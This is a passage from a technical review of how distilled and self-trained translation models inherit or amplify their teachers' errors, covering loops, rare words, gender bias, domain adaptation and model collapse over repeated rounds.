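The size of the effect is surprising because the baselines were trained on all of the human translations, while the students were trained on teacher output that reproduced, on average, only 18.4% of them word for word. The students also memorized wording that came from the teachers, which made up 59% of all their memorized examples. One student, given only the start of an English line about the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic, added the name of a website that appeared at the end of the teacher's translation. The teacher did not add it when given the same fragment.

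Students looped 31% more than the baselines on average, ranging from 62% more for French–German to slightly less for Polish–English. They also looped more than their teachers in all five pairs, but so did the baselines, which suggests that smaller models are more prone to loops. Distillation therefore cannot explain all of the students' increase over their teachers, and the comparison with the baselines is more informative.

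Detached hallucinations followed the same pattern as memorized text. Students produced 14% more of them than the baselines did, but no more than their teachers. To identify these hallucinations, Dankers and Raunak counted translations that a model gave for at least five different source sentences. They excluded translations that a learned metric rated as good, which removes most of the harmless paraphrases.

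The results are less consistent on text from outside the training data. On poetry, the French–German student looped almost three times as often as its baseline, but the English–German student looped less often than its baseline. All these faults are rare, and even the worst student in the table looped in fewer than one in a thousand translations. But a reader of a medical leaflet would find a loop or an unrelated sentence much worse than an awkward phrase.

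### Better translations of bad training pairs

The same students did better than both their teachers and the baselines on the lowest-quality training data. Dankers and Raunak sorted training pairs by quality, using a reference-free version of COMET, and then had all three models translate the source sentences again. Where the human-made pair had scored below 0.6, the student's translations scored highest and the teacher's lowest.

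One such pair matched a French line about a cheese called Pikauba with a German line about the world's most expensive cheese, which is made from donkey's milk. The teacher's translation turned Pikauba into the dairy's location and scored 0.47, the same as the baseline. The student's translation, "the history of Pikauba by the Hamel dairy", was still not quite right but scored 0.62.

Mismatched targets like this one follow no pattern, so a teacher seldom learns them and usually translates the source instead. Its translations replace the mismatches in the student's training data, making that data cleaner than the baseline's. The student in turn reproduces fewer of the teacher's translations where the original pair was bad, and very few of those in which the teacher had little confidence.

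Memorized text passes through this filter because the teacher reproduces it word for word with high confidence. This does not explain why the student memorizes more of it than the baseline does. Cleaner data may let the student use less capacity on mismatched pairs and fit the rest more closely, but the experiments do not test this.

Distillation therefore reduced one class of errors and increased another in the same models. In both comparisons, the models improved on bad pairs instead of amplifying errors, although this result comes from an automatic metric, not human judges.

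### Search, student size and a better-prepared teacher

The 31% increase in loops does not carry over to the usual way of making the data, the method of Kim and Rush, which uses beam search. The teachers in the main experiments translated greedily, taking the most probable next word at each step. When Dankers and Raunak switched to beam search in two language pairs, the students produced fewer loops than the baseline.

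Beam search helped less with the other faults. Detached hallucinations fell slightly but stayed well above the baseline. Memorization stayed above the baseline for French–German and fell just below it for the other pair, though even matching the baseline is high for a student that saw so few of the original targets. The students' translation quality dropped a little in one pair and hardly changed in the other.

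Beam search also helps less when the teacher must supply many translations of each sentence. Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained students on ten translations of each sentence instead of one. Hallucinations became rarer in most language pairs. But from English into Bambara, where the teacher was especially poor, students trained on the ten best results of beam search hallucinated more than students trained on the single best. A weak teacher produces few good translations, so more of its lower-ranked ones are bad. These results compare students with one another, so they show how the choice of training data changes the errors, but not whether students make more errors than the teacher.

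Using a larger student does not solve the problem either. When Dankers and Raunak used a student as large as the teacher, it translated better than the teacher and memorized less, but hallucinated more.

They had more success with the teacher. Their method, Adaptive-SeqKD, briefly trains the teacher on good data before the teacher translates anything for the student. It selects this data without an outside measure of quality, taking 500,000 pairs from the original corpus whose targets the teacher already reproduces almost exactly and with high confidence, and leaving out very short sentences. The teacher trains on these pairs for 200 steps, compared with 300,000 in its original training.

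The adapted teachers looped 55% less often, and their students looped 59% less often than ordinary students. BLEU hardly changed. If the average reduction applied to the English–German student, its rate would fall from 21 to about 9 loops per 100,000 translations, below the baseline's 14. Memorization fell by 24% on average, but the results varied so much between language pairs that this figure is uncertain.

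This is the most direct evidence that students inherit loops, because Dankers and Raunak changed nothing except the teacher's translations. The choice of pairs also mattered. After the same amount of extra training on 500,000 randomly chosen pairs, the students looped 10% more often than before.

### Rare words

Loops and memorized text are extreme failures. The medical leaflets raise a more ordinary worry, that a student will mistranslate the uncommon words that a specialist text depends on.

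*Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Chinese–English training data. The name of Newmarket, an English town, occurs three times, and the human translators got it right each time. The teacher produced "Newmargot", "Newmarquette" and "Newmarquite". The student cannot average these errors away, because the correct name never appears in its training data.

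The students in that study were mostly non-autoregressive systems, which write all the words of a translation at once and depend heavily on distilled data. To measure their word choice, Ding and colleagues computed the average probability that a system assigns to the correct translation of a source word. For English–German, distillation raised this average from 74.3% to 76.3% over all words but lowered it from 72.5% to 68.4% for rare words. A stronger teacher made results better on frequent words and worse on rare ones.

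The same happens in ordinary systems that write one word after another. In a companion paper, *Rejuvenating Low-Frequency Words* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the English–German teacher reached 73.0% on rare words. A smaller student reached 72.8% when it learned from human translations and 70.9% when it learned from the teacher's translations. On frequent words, learning from the teacher raised the student's score from 80.2% to 82.5%.

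On rare words, the distilled student did worse than both its teacher and a model of the same size trained on the original data, so distillation amplified errors by either comparison. The same-size model almost matched the teacher, so the student's size explains very little of the drop.

The likely cause is the sharpening described earlier. A teacher uses rare words less often than human translators do, so its student has fewer chances to learn them. In the non-autoregressive English–German systems, distillation reduced the share of rare words in the output from 10.3% to 7.6%. These figures show a general loss of rare words, and only examples like Newmarket trace a specific mistake to the teacher.

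Ding and colleagues checked the translations of 50 Chinese sentences by hand and found that the overall rate of mistranslated content words fell from 34.3% to 30.1% with distillation. Distillation may still make translations of drug names and technical terms worse, and a developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss this.

### Gender and omissions

A student can also learn to ignore information that its teacher lacked. For example, a speech translation system that works directly from a recording can use the speaker's voice to help it choose between masculine and feminine forms, but a text system used as its teacher has only the transcript.

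Gaido, Di Gangi and colleagues (2020), in *On Knowledge Distillation for Direct Speech Translation*, trained an English–Italian speech system with a text system as its teacher. They tested it on words whose form depends on the speaker's gender. They scored male and female speakers separately, subtracting the percentage of wrong forms from the percentage of right ones, and called the difference between the two scores the gender gap. The gap was 92.0 points for the text teacher, which mostly used masculine forms. It was 71.5 for the distilled student and 40.0 for a speech system trained without this teacher.

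The student had the recordings and still moved most of the way toward its teacher's habit. This is strong evidence that the student inherited the habit and that it shows the habit more strongly than a speech system trained without distillation, but not more strongly than the teacher. The figure of 40.0 comes from an earlier study with a different system, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Further training on human translations reduced the student's gap to 51.9.

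When a recording contained several sentences, the student also tended to translate only the first. Gaido and colleagues attribute this to the text teacher, which was trained mainly on single sentences and so gave a high probability to ending the translation after a full stop. The student also used more generic words and verb tenses. After the training on human translations, it no longer stopped early, and BLEU rose from 22.8 to 27.7. The researchers found these faults by reading the translations that had improved most, but did not count them, so the omissions suggest that the student inherited the teacher's fault but cannot show that it amplified it.

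These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word as well as from its finished translations. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) provides a cleaner test of forward translation, using self-training. Saunders and Byrne took English sentences containing words such as "he" or "woman" from the training data. They trained finished systems further on these sentences, paired with either the original human translations or the system's own.

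The test sentences mention people in various professions and use a pronoun to make each person's gender clear, as in "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy." The table shows each system's F1 score for men minus its score for women. F1 combines missed and false identifications, and a difference of zero would mean the system treated men and women equally.

| Target language | Before further training | After training on human translations | After training on own translations |
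|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18.6 | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| Spanish | 36.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Hebrew | 15.1 | 12.2 | 23.0 |

In all three languages, the model trained on the system's own translations had a larger gap than a similar model trained on human translations of the same sentences, which is amplification relative to the original data. Relative to the system that produced the translations, the gap was slightly larger for German, much larger for Hebrew and smaller for Spanish. The Hebrew system had learned from only 185,000 sentence pairs, compared with at least 10 million for each of the others, so its translations were probably the least reliable.

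For German, BLEU rose from 42.7 to 43.3 with the system's own translations and fell to 41.8 with the human ones, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen the more biased system.

More recent results for African languages point the same way but are weaker evidence. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues report that accuracy on a gender test fell between teacher and student from 52.9% to 49.2% for Swahili, from 52.7% to 49.4% for Igbo, and from 58.3% to 50.8% for Bambara. These drops look like amplification relative to the teacher, but none of these languages distinguishes "he" from "she" in its pronouns, so many translations suit both readings and scores near 50% mean little. The test also used the teacher model as the judge, which may favor the teacher's wording.

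### Students of large language models

Dankers and Raunak did not test large language models as teachers. Their teachers were trained on the same corpus that they translated for the student, so text could pass from the corpus through the teacher to the student. A large language model, by contrast, has learned knowledge and habits from far more text, and a developer usually cannot check which of its phrases are memorized.

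Studies of language models outside translation have found related faults. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but got wrong afterward. The students repeatedly gave fluent, confident answers with false facts. The paper attributes this to teachers whose training had rewarded them for sounding certain, and argues that students copy the overconfidence even where they lack the knowledge. Students also fell into repetition, from which they rarely recovered. Because the paper selected cases where students got worse after distillation, the examples cannot show how common these faults are or whether the teachers had them less often.

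A student can translate better overall than its language-model teacher. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) describes experiments on Xhosa in which students learned from the steps a teacher had taken toward a translation, including its drafts. A student with 4 billion parameters translated better than its teacher with 27 billion. When the teacher also had 4 billion parameters, learning its steps gave worse results than learning final translations alone. The paper's explanation is that a teacher's drafts help only when they are better than the human reference. These are average scores, so they don't show which of the larger teacher's mistakes the student kept.

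## Adapting to a new domain

When a developer adapts a trained system to a new domain such as medical leaflets, the only target translations are often machine-generated, so there are no human translations to outweigh the teacher's mistakes. Translation quality still improved in most of the few experiments on this kind of adaptation.

### What changes when the system is already trained

Developers adapt a system because it translates the new domain poorly, but in self-training the same system produces the training targets. A stronger teacher helps only if it translates the domain's terms correctly. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) reports a test of GPT 4.1, a large language model from the same year, on terms with several possible translations. The model used one of the possible translations 86.9% of the time, but the one that fit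 the context only 43.5% of the time. Random choice would have been right 24.9% of the time. Most of the model's mistakes were therefore translations that would have been right in another context.

Rarer terms can cause worse failures. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) evaluates three commercial language models' translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. All three models failed catastrophically on passages where more than 30% of the terms were rare, and readers who didn't know Greek could miss serious errors because the output was fluent. Galen is an extreme case, because models have far more modern medical text to learn from.

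The training set is also much smaller. In *Distill, Adapt, Distill*, Gordon and Duh (2020) used 28 to 51 million general sentence pairs per language, but only 15,000 to 821,000 pairs from each special domain, and allowed up to 100 passes over the data. With so few examples, each one has more influence. Saunders notes that misaligned sentence fragments in an adaptation set can make the adapted system produce nonsense.

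Specialist text also tends to repeat the same words. One test set from an online jewelry shop has 886 English sentences but only 874 different words. If the teacher mistranslates one of the shop's common words, the student trains on that mistake many times.

### An invented term list

Suppose a developer collects 2,000 English sentences from leaflets for injectable drugs. A general system translates them into German and then trains on its own translations for five passes. The table tracks five terms, including "prime". To prime a pen is to push the air out before an injection, but the German verb *grundieren* means to apply an undercoat of paint.

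| English term | Correct German | What the teacher wrote | Wrong examples in one pass | In five passes | Student's errors on the same sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dose | *Dosis* | *Dosis* 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| needle | *Nadel* | *Nadel* 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pen | *Pen* | *Stift* 360, *Pen* 40 | 360 | 1,800 | 400 |
| vial | *Durchstechflasche* | *Durchstechflasche* 90, *Phiole* 30, *Ampulle* 30 | 60 | 300 | 0 |
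| prime | *entlüften* | *grundieren* 50 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| **Total** | | 2,000 | 470 | 2,350 | 450 |

The last column assumes that the student always writes the teacher's most common translation, and that nothing in the sentences indicates when the teacher chose a different one. Under these assumptions, the student stops making the scattered errors with "vial", inherits the error with "prime", and amplifies the error with "pen" from 360 cases to 400. The total falls from 470 to 450 despite the increase for "pen".

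If the developer had instead mixed these 2,000 pairs into 4 million human-made ones, they would be about one training example in 2,000. A few hundred human translations with *Pen* would be enough to outnumber the teacher's *Stift*. But in adaptation, the machine-made pairs are the whole training set, so *Pen* appears only in the 40 sentences where the teacher got the word right.

The developer chooses the number of passes. Fewer passes or smaller updates would leave the student closer to where it started, which would limit both the damage and what the student can gain from the correct translations.

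### The case for adapting this way

The strongest reason to use forward translation is that its source sentences are the kind the system will have to translate. Back-translation needs a reverse system and German text, which may cover different topics or, for a new device, may not exist at all.

In *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of topics matters. They built French–English systems for European Parliament proceedings from 20,000 human-made sentence pairs and 100,000 further sentences in each language, and varied the English text between parliamentary proceedings and film subtitles. Back-translation worked better when the English text also came from the parliament. When it came entirely from subtitles, self-training worked better, and back-translation needed about three times as much English text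 to match it.

They found a similar advantage for self-training from English into Burmese. The baseline scored 28.1 BLEU, back-translation raised this to 30.0, self-training to 31.9, and the two together to 32.4. However, they had 5 million English sentences and only 100,000 Burmese ones, so part of the advantage may come from having more English text. From Nepali into English, where they had 1.8 million sentences in each language, the two methods were nearly equal, at 22.3 for back-translation and 22.1 for self-training.

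These results show that relevant source text is valuable, but they don't test the kind of adaptation the objection is about. Shen and colleagues trained each system from scratch, always included human-made pairs, and gave those pairs extra weight. They also expected that a model might reinforce its own mistakes, so they used only its highest-confidence translations and added noise to the source sentences.

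A student that starts as a general system also keeps much of what it learned before. It learned German grammar and the translations of ordinary words from millions of human-translated sentence pairs, and a short round of training on leaflets does not necessarily erase this. The machine-made targets may only have to teach it the domain's sentence patterns, which a teacher can get right even when it gets some terms wrong.

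### Printer manuals and a jewelry shop

Chinea-Ríos, Peris and Casacuberta (2017), in *Adapting Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Synthetic Data*, adapted a general English–Spanish system to three kinds of text: printer manuals, information technology, and the jewelry shop's pages. They first trained the system on 1.5 million pairs from the web. The adaptation had three steps:

1. They represented each test sentence as a vector and took the average. From a pool of 30 million other English sentences, they kept those at least as close to the average as the most distant test sentence was. This gave 150,000 to 300,000 sentences per domain.
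2. They split these sentences between the neural system and Moses, a phrase-based statistical system, and had both translate their share.
3. They trained the neural system further on the machine translations alone.

| Test text | BLEU: neural system before | BLEU: Moses | BLEU: neural system after | Words per sentence: before | After | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer manuals | 20.4 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
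| Information technology | 29.0 | 33.4 | 34.1 | 15.3 | 17.8 | 20.3 |
| Jewelry shop | 16.9 | 21.1 | 25.5 | 14.1 | 8.7 | 9.7 |

BLEU rose by 5 to 9 points, but several things besides better word choice contributed. Moses scored higher than the neural system in all three domains, so the gain came partly from distilling a better teacher. The original system also produced far too many words for the short sentences in the manuals and the shop. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. For the manuals, it fell from 94.5 to 56.7, and Chinea-Ríos and colleagues attribute much of the drop to shorter output.

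The selected sentences also came from news text and were only loosely related to the domains. One sentence chosen for the jewelry shop was about pasta being inexpensive and romantic. The best results came after training on only about 15,000 examples, so the system was never trained on most of the selected sentences. This is far less repetition than the five passes in the invented example, and it gave the system less chance to reinforce a wrong specialist term.

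The published example translations show mixed results from adaptation. In a sentence about apps for Windows 8, Moses translated "windows" as *ventanas*, the kind in a wall, and the adapted system did not copy this error. But both systems wrote the singular *debería* for "should", where the plural subject requires *deberían*. The neural system had used a plural verb before adaptation, so it may have picked up this error from Moses, though one sentence isn't enough to prove it. In the jewelry text, adaptation removed a stray reference to film from a description of silver strips, but the translation still left out "intertwined". Chinea-Ríos and colleagues did not count such errors or ask people to rate the translations, and named human evaluation as the next step.

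### Shoppers' questions

Gain, Appicharla and colleagues (2023) later ran a cleaner test of self-training, with human ratings, in *Reference Free Domain Adaptation for Translation of Noisy Questions*. They used questions that customers had typed on Flipkart, an Indian shopping site. The questions are full of mistakes, and many lack a question mark. The researchers translated 50,000 of them with a general English–Hindi system, then trained the system further on its own translations.

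The researchers argued that errors in the source text would cause errors in the targets and spread through training. Yet self-training raised BLEU from 43.8 to 45.3. Raters at an e-commerce company judged 32.2% of translations bad before adaptation and 28.4% after. The share rated good rose from 7.8% to 9.4%.

The raters also recorded the most serious error in each translation. Missing words fell from 12.0% to 8.4%, while bad word choices rose from 21.8% to 23.8%. Self-training may have made word choice worse, but the increase could also come from recording only one error per translation. A translation with both faults would count under missing words at first, then under word choice once the missing words were restored.

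One kind of mistake seems to have persisted. The system often translated a question without a question mark as a statement. For a badly typed question about whether a product works with a Hyundai i10, it wrote "It supports Hyundai i10" in Hindi both before and after adaptation. Adding the missing question marks to the test questions raised BLEU by 2.8 points for the original system and 3.6 for the adapted one. If self-training had taught the system to recognize unmarked questions, the marks should have helped the adapted system less. Part of both gains may come from the question mark matching the reference, but the pattern fits the prediction that a system cannot unlearn an error it makes consistently.

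Gain and colleagues got a better result, 47.2 BLEU, by rewarding the system for translations that were fluent and close in meaning to the source, without using any machine-written targets. Forward translation therefore helped, but it was not the best use of the questions. A brief search for other work on noisy user text found no study in which forward translation did harm.

### Adapting to the document itself

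Forward translation can even use the document that a customer wants translated. Saunders mentions this option, and Ueffing and colleagues had tried it with phrase tables. Competition teams later used this method with several teachers. In *Transductive Ensemble Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) had several models translate the test text, then trained one strong model on all the translations. They report significant gains between English and German and between English and Finnish, and the gains grew with the number of models. In *Tencent Neural Machine Translation Systems for the WMT20 News Translation Task*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure in several rounds and improved further on their combined models. But news is the kind of text that such systems translate best, so their teachers were much more reliable than a general system would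 be on leaflets.

The adapted system may also get worse at translating text outside the new domain. In *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021*, Ding, Wu and Tao (2021) trained their Swahili–English competition system on its own translations of the official validation and test sentences. Its score rose on the validation sentences but fell on sentences held out from the original training data. Such a drop matters if customers keep using the adapted system for other text, but hardly matters if the developer discards it after one document.

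For terminology, the likely effect is more consistency, whether the system's most frequent choice is right or wrong.

### Teachers that have seen the domain

A teacher should make fewer such mistakes if it has first trained on human translations in the domain. Gordon and Duh tested this on TED talks and patent abstracts, translating into English from German, Russian and Chinese. They compared two large teachers, one trained only on the domain's human-translated pairs and the other trained on general text and then on the same pairs. Each teacher retranslated the source side of those pairs to train smaller students.

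The table gives BLEU scores for students of one size. These students had learned general translation from another large teacher before they trained on the domain.

| Text | Domain-only teacher | Adapted teacher | Student with human targets | Student of domain-only teacher | Student of adapted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German TED | 29.25 | 37.64 | 35.33 | 35.11 | 35.57 |
| Russian TED | 19.38 | 26.57 | 24.30 | 23.97 | 24.95 |
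| Chinese TED | 14.79 | 20.45 | 19.32 | 19.17 | 19.48 |
| German patents | 48.31 | 48.56 | 48.31 | 48.79 | 48.35 |
| Russian patents | 21.36 | 37.08 | 35.18 | 34.27 | 35.10 |
| Chinese patents | 31.02 | 36.80 | 34.52 | 34.89 | 35.55 |

Across three student sizes, training on the adapted teacher's translations gave better results than training on human ones in 16 of 18 comparisons, and the results were less than 0.1 points worse in the other two. Training on the domain-only teacher's translations gave worse results than training on human ones in 13 of 18, by up to 0.9 points.

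That loss is small given how weak the teachers were. The Russian patent teacher scored 21.36, while its student scored 34.27. But the teacher had trained on human translations of the same sentences it translated for the student, so those translations were probably much better than its score on new text suggests. Gordon and Duh also trained students further on the original human translations and reported those scores whenever they were higher. Both practices protect the student from the teacher's errors, but a developer without human translations of leaflets can't use either.

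The experiments also show that, in adaptation, the student gets general knowledge mainly from its own earlier training, and that the teacher's translations of a small domain add little to it. For Russian patents, the adapted teacher scored almost 16 points higher than the domain-only teacher. A student of the same size that started from random parameters did not benefit, scoring 23.50 with the adapted teacher and 23.70 with the domain-only one. When the student instead started from a general model and trained on human targets without a teacher, it scored about 35.

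Currey, Mathur and Dinu (2020), in *Distilling Multiple Domains for Neural Machine Translation*, compared one teacher for all domains with a separate teacher for each. Their German–English data covered parliamentary proceedings, law, software and medicine, with 360,000 medical sentence pairs from European Medicines Agency documents. They trained each student from scratch on human translations and teacher translations. On medical text, a baseline without a teacher scored 54.8 BLEU, the student trained with a single teacher scored 55.7, and the student trained with specialist teachers scored 57.1. When they repeated sentences from the smaller domains to balance the data, the scores rose to 56.8, 58.0 and 58.8 respectively.

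Specialization can also make a teacher worse. In English–French, the biomedical teacher scored 41.8 on biomedical text, while an ordinary model trained on all domains scored 45.4. The training and test texts seem to have differed, since a classifier labeled 99.2% of the biomedical training sentences as biomedical but only 77.7% of the test sentences. The student still scored 44.9, much closer to the ordinary model than to the biomedical teacher, presumably because half of its training targets were human translations. On informal text from Reddit, the student scored 35.5, slightly above the ordinary model's 34.8, although the Reddit teacher scored only 34.2.

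Neither study tested a teacher trained without any human translations from the domain. Even Currey and colleagues' single teacher was trained on all 360,000 medical pairs. The results favor adapting the teacher on real pairs first, but a developer who uses forward translation because no such pairs exist cannot do this.

### Language models as teachers

A large language model may already know the domain, which would remove much of the problem. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that adapted a translation model to a domain with machine-written targets and then evaluated it with human ratings or a count of terminology errors. The survey *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025) reports large BLEU gains from domain adaptation with data written by language models, but calls the advantage over other methods contested.

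The closest evidence comes from general training and from medical question answering. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate parliamentary proceedings from English into seven low-resource languages. Human judges found the translations generally good, and training on them substantially improved translation systems. But the aim was to improve translation for those languages in general, not to adapt a finished system to a specialist domain.

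Two medical projects from November 2026 show how good such targets are. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compares human and machine translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Raters gave the human translations 4.53 out of 5 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, compared with 4.18 and 3.86 for the machine translations. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes an automatic check of 10,363 GPT-5.4 translations, which used other models and a list of approved Swedish terms to find and repair errors. It corrected 1,063 translations and left 624 with a confirmed error but no accepted correction. Both projects used translated data to train models that answer medical questions, so neither shows how often a translation model trained on such data would repeat these errors.

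Developers can also adapt a language model without training it, by putting example translations in the prompt. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation*, compared examples retrieved from existing translations with examples that a model wrote itself. Retrieved examples consistently gave better results, though self-written ones could bring a weaker model up to the level of a larger model without examples. They also found that a popular multi-domain benchmark tests adaptation to a style of writing more than to a subject. A system could therefore improve on that benchmark and still get a subject's terms wrong, for example by translating "injection pen" as *Stift*.

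## Repeated training on machine output

Developers can use a student model as the next teacher. It translates the source text again, and a new student trains on those translations. If this is repeated, small changes in each round can add up. A similar cycle occurs unintentionally when people publish machine translations online and developers later collect them as training data.

### A model of many rounds

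Take again the teacher that writes *Stift* with probability 0.6 and *Pen* with probability 0.4. The odds of the error are 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. Suppose that each round of translating and training squares these odds. This lies between sampling, which leaves the odds unchanged on average, and always taking the likeliest wording, which settles the matter in one round. If $p_t$ is the probability of the error after $t$ rounds, then

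$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t^2}{p_t^2 + (1-p_t)^2}.$$

An error that starts above one half takes over, and one that starts below it disappears.

Now suppose that a fixed share $\lambda$ of the training pairs in every round is real, and that human translators always write *Pen*. The error can then come only from the machine-made pairs:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{p_t^2}{p_t^2 + (1-p_t)^2}$$

| Error at the start | Real pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Long run |
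|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | none | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.40 | none | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0 |

With 10% real pairs the error still grows, but it stops short of 1. To find where it stops, set $p_{t+1} = p_t = p$. Apart from $p = 0$, this gives

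$$2p^2 - (3-\lambda)p + 1 = 0.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ the solutions are 0.565 and 0.885. An error that starts above 0.565 settles at 0.885, and one that starts below it dies out. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, about 17%, the equation has no solution and every error dies out, though not always quickly. With 20% real pairs, an error the teacher makes every time takes ten rounds to fall below one half.

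The 17% figure depends on the squaring. If the teacher always outputs its most likely wording, real pairs must make up more than half of the data to remove an error that starts above 50%.

The real pairs must also contain the word in question. If a million human-translated news sentences never mention an injection pen, $\lambda$ is still zero for *Pen*. The first row of the table therefore applies to a developer who uses forward translation because no human-translated leaflets exist. The model leaves out the smoothing that lets systems correct some of their own mistakes, so it applies best to errors that recur across similar sentences.

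### The slow loss of rare wordings

Sampling avoids this sharpening, but it can lose wordings by chance. Suppose a correct but unusual wording makes up 1% of a teacher's translations of some phrase, and the phrase occurs 100 times in the source text. The chance that the sampled translations never contain the wording is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A student that reproduces the proportions in its training data will then never use the wording, and neither will later models trained on its output. If the wording survives, it runs a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has been lost is about 63% after three rounds and 73% after five. If the phrase occurred 10,000 times, losing the wording in a single round would be practically impossible.

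Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, work out how this process ends. If the sample size stays fixed and no real data is added, one wording eventually replaces all the others. Each wording's chance of being the one that remains equals its share at the start. The unusual wording therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing, and *Stift* has a 60% chance of becoming the only translation. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this end state total collapse.

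For common words, losing a wording takes many rounds, and new human translations that contain a lost wording can bring it back. Sharpening removes wordings much faster, since squaring the odds cuts a wording's probability from 1% to about 0.01% in one round.

### Model collapse and the reply

Shumailov and colleagues call such a decline over generations of models "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and often varies little. They name finite samples as the main cause, but collapse can also arise because a network cannot represent the true distribution or because training fails to find the best parameters.

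Like repeated forward translation, their experiment with language models kept the inputs real. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every 64-token passage in the collection, the model then generated the next 64 tokens with beam search. They trained the next model on these continuations, and so on.

When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real test text rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation, performance declined only slightly. The model's perplexity was 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the models trained purely on generated text had learned most of what the new domain required, which is fairly good news for a developer who wants to adapt a system.

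Individual outputs were worse than the averages suggest. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Shumailov and colleagues found that later models produced more text that the original model rated as likely, as expected from sharpening, but also some that the original model would never have produced. Penalizing repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity. A translation system is less likely to drift this way because the source sentence restricts its output far more than an opening passage restricts its continuation.

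*ForTIFAI* (2025) also attributes part of the decline to beam search and similar methods, which favor likely text and so create a bias that the next model inherits and amplifies. In one of the paper's tests, a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model predicted its own text with much higher confidence than unseen text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied to a 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' work. They object that real data does not normally vanish when a new model appears. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new set of stories. In one version of the experiment the new stories replaced the old data, and in the other they joined everything collected so far. The loss on test stories rose with replacement. With accumulation it stayed level or fell, even when the models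 wrote at a temperature of 0.3, a setting that sharpens the probability of each token by a power of about 3.3. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data here was machine-made too.)

They also worked out a simple case mathematically, linear regression in which every round adds new random noise to the targets. After $n$ rounds the expected error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6},$$

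where $c$ depends on the noise, the number of dimensions and the sample size. After ten rounds, the error is $10c$ with replacement and $1.55c$ with accumulation. The $n$th batch makes up only $1/n$ of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model by only $1/n$ as much, and the squared error contains the square of that.

The noise in this proof averages out to zero, so the result covers scattered errors. Suppose instead that every round pushes the model in the same direction by an amount $b$, as beam search might by favoring common wordings. The same derivation then gives a total shift of

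$$b\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

which has no upper limit. It does grow slowly, reaching $2.9b$ after ten rounds and $5.2b$ after a hundred. Gerstgrasser and colleagues always sampled their synthetic data and left deterministic decoding, the usual choice in forward translation, for later work. Accumulation did not preserve everything either. In a test with pictures of faces, the models still varied the major features but seemed to stop drawing glasses and accessories.

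The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any rise in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit, so two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the reply, take the loss of rare cases seriously, but they consider the catastrophic scenarios easy to avoid because many of them assume that developers delete their data after every round.

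Their argument concerns general models trained on text from the whole web. It is less reassuring for a developer who has no human translations to keep and retranslates the same leaflets in every round, because the new translations replace the old ones.

### Translation systems over several rounds

He and colleagues' system gained more than six BLEU points over three rounds, but it had real sentence pairs to return to. *CycleDistill* comes closer to training without real pairs. It trained a language model for three rounds on the model's own English translations of the same sentences. The table gives scores on chrF, a metric closely related to ChrF++.

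| Model | Source language | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Bengali | 41.4 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| | Hindi | 47.9 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
| | Malayalam | 39.9 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Bengali | 29.2 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 38.9 |
| | Hindi | 33.6 | 29.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 |
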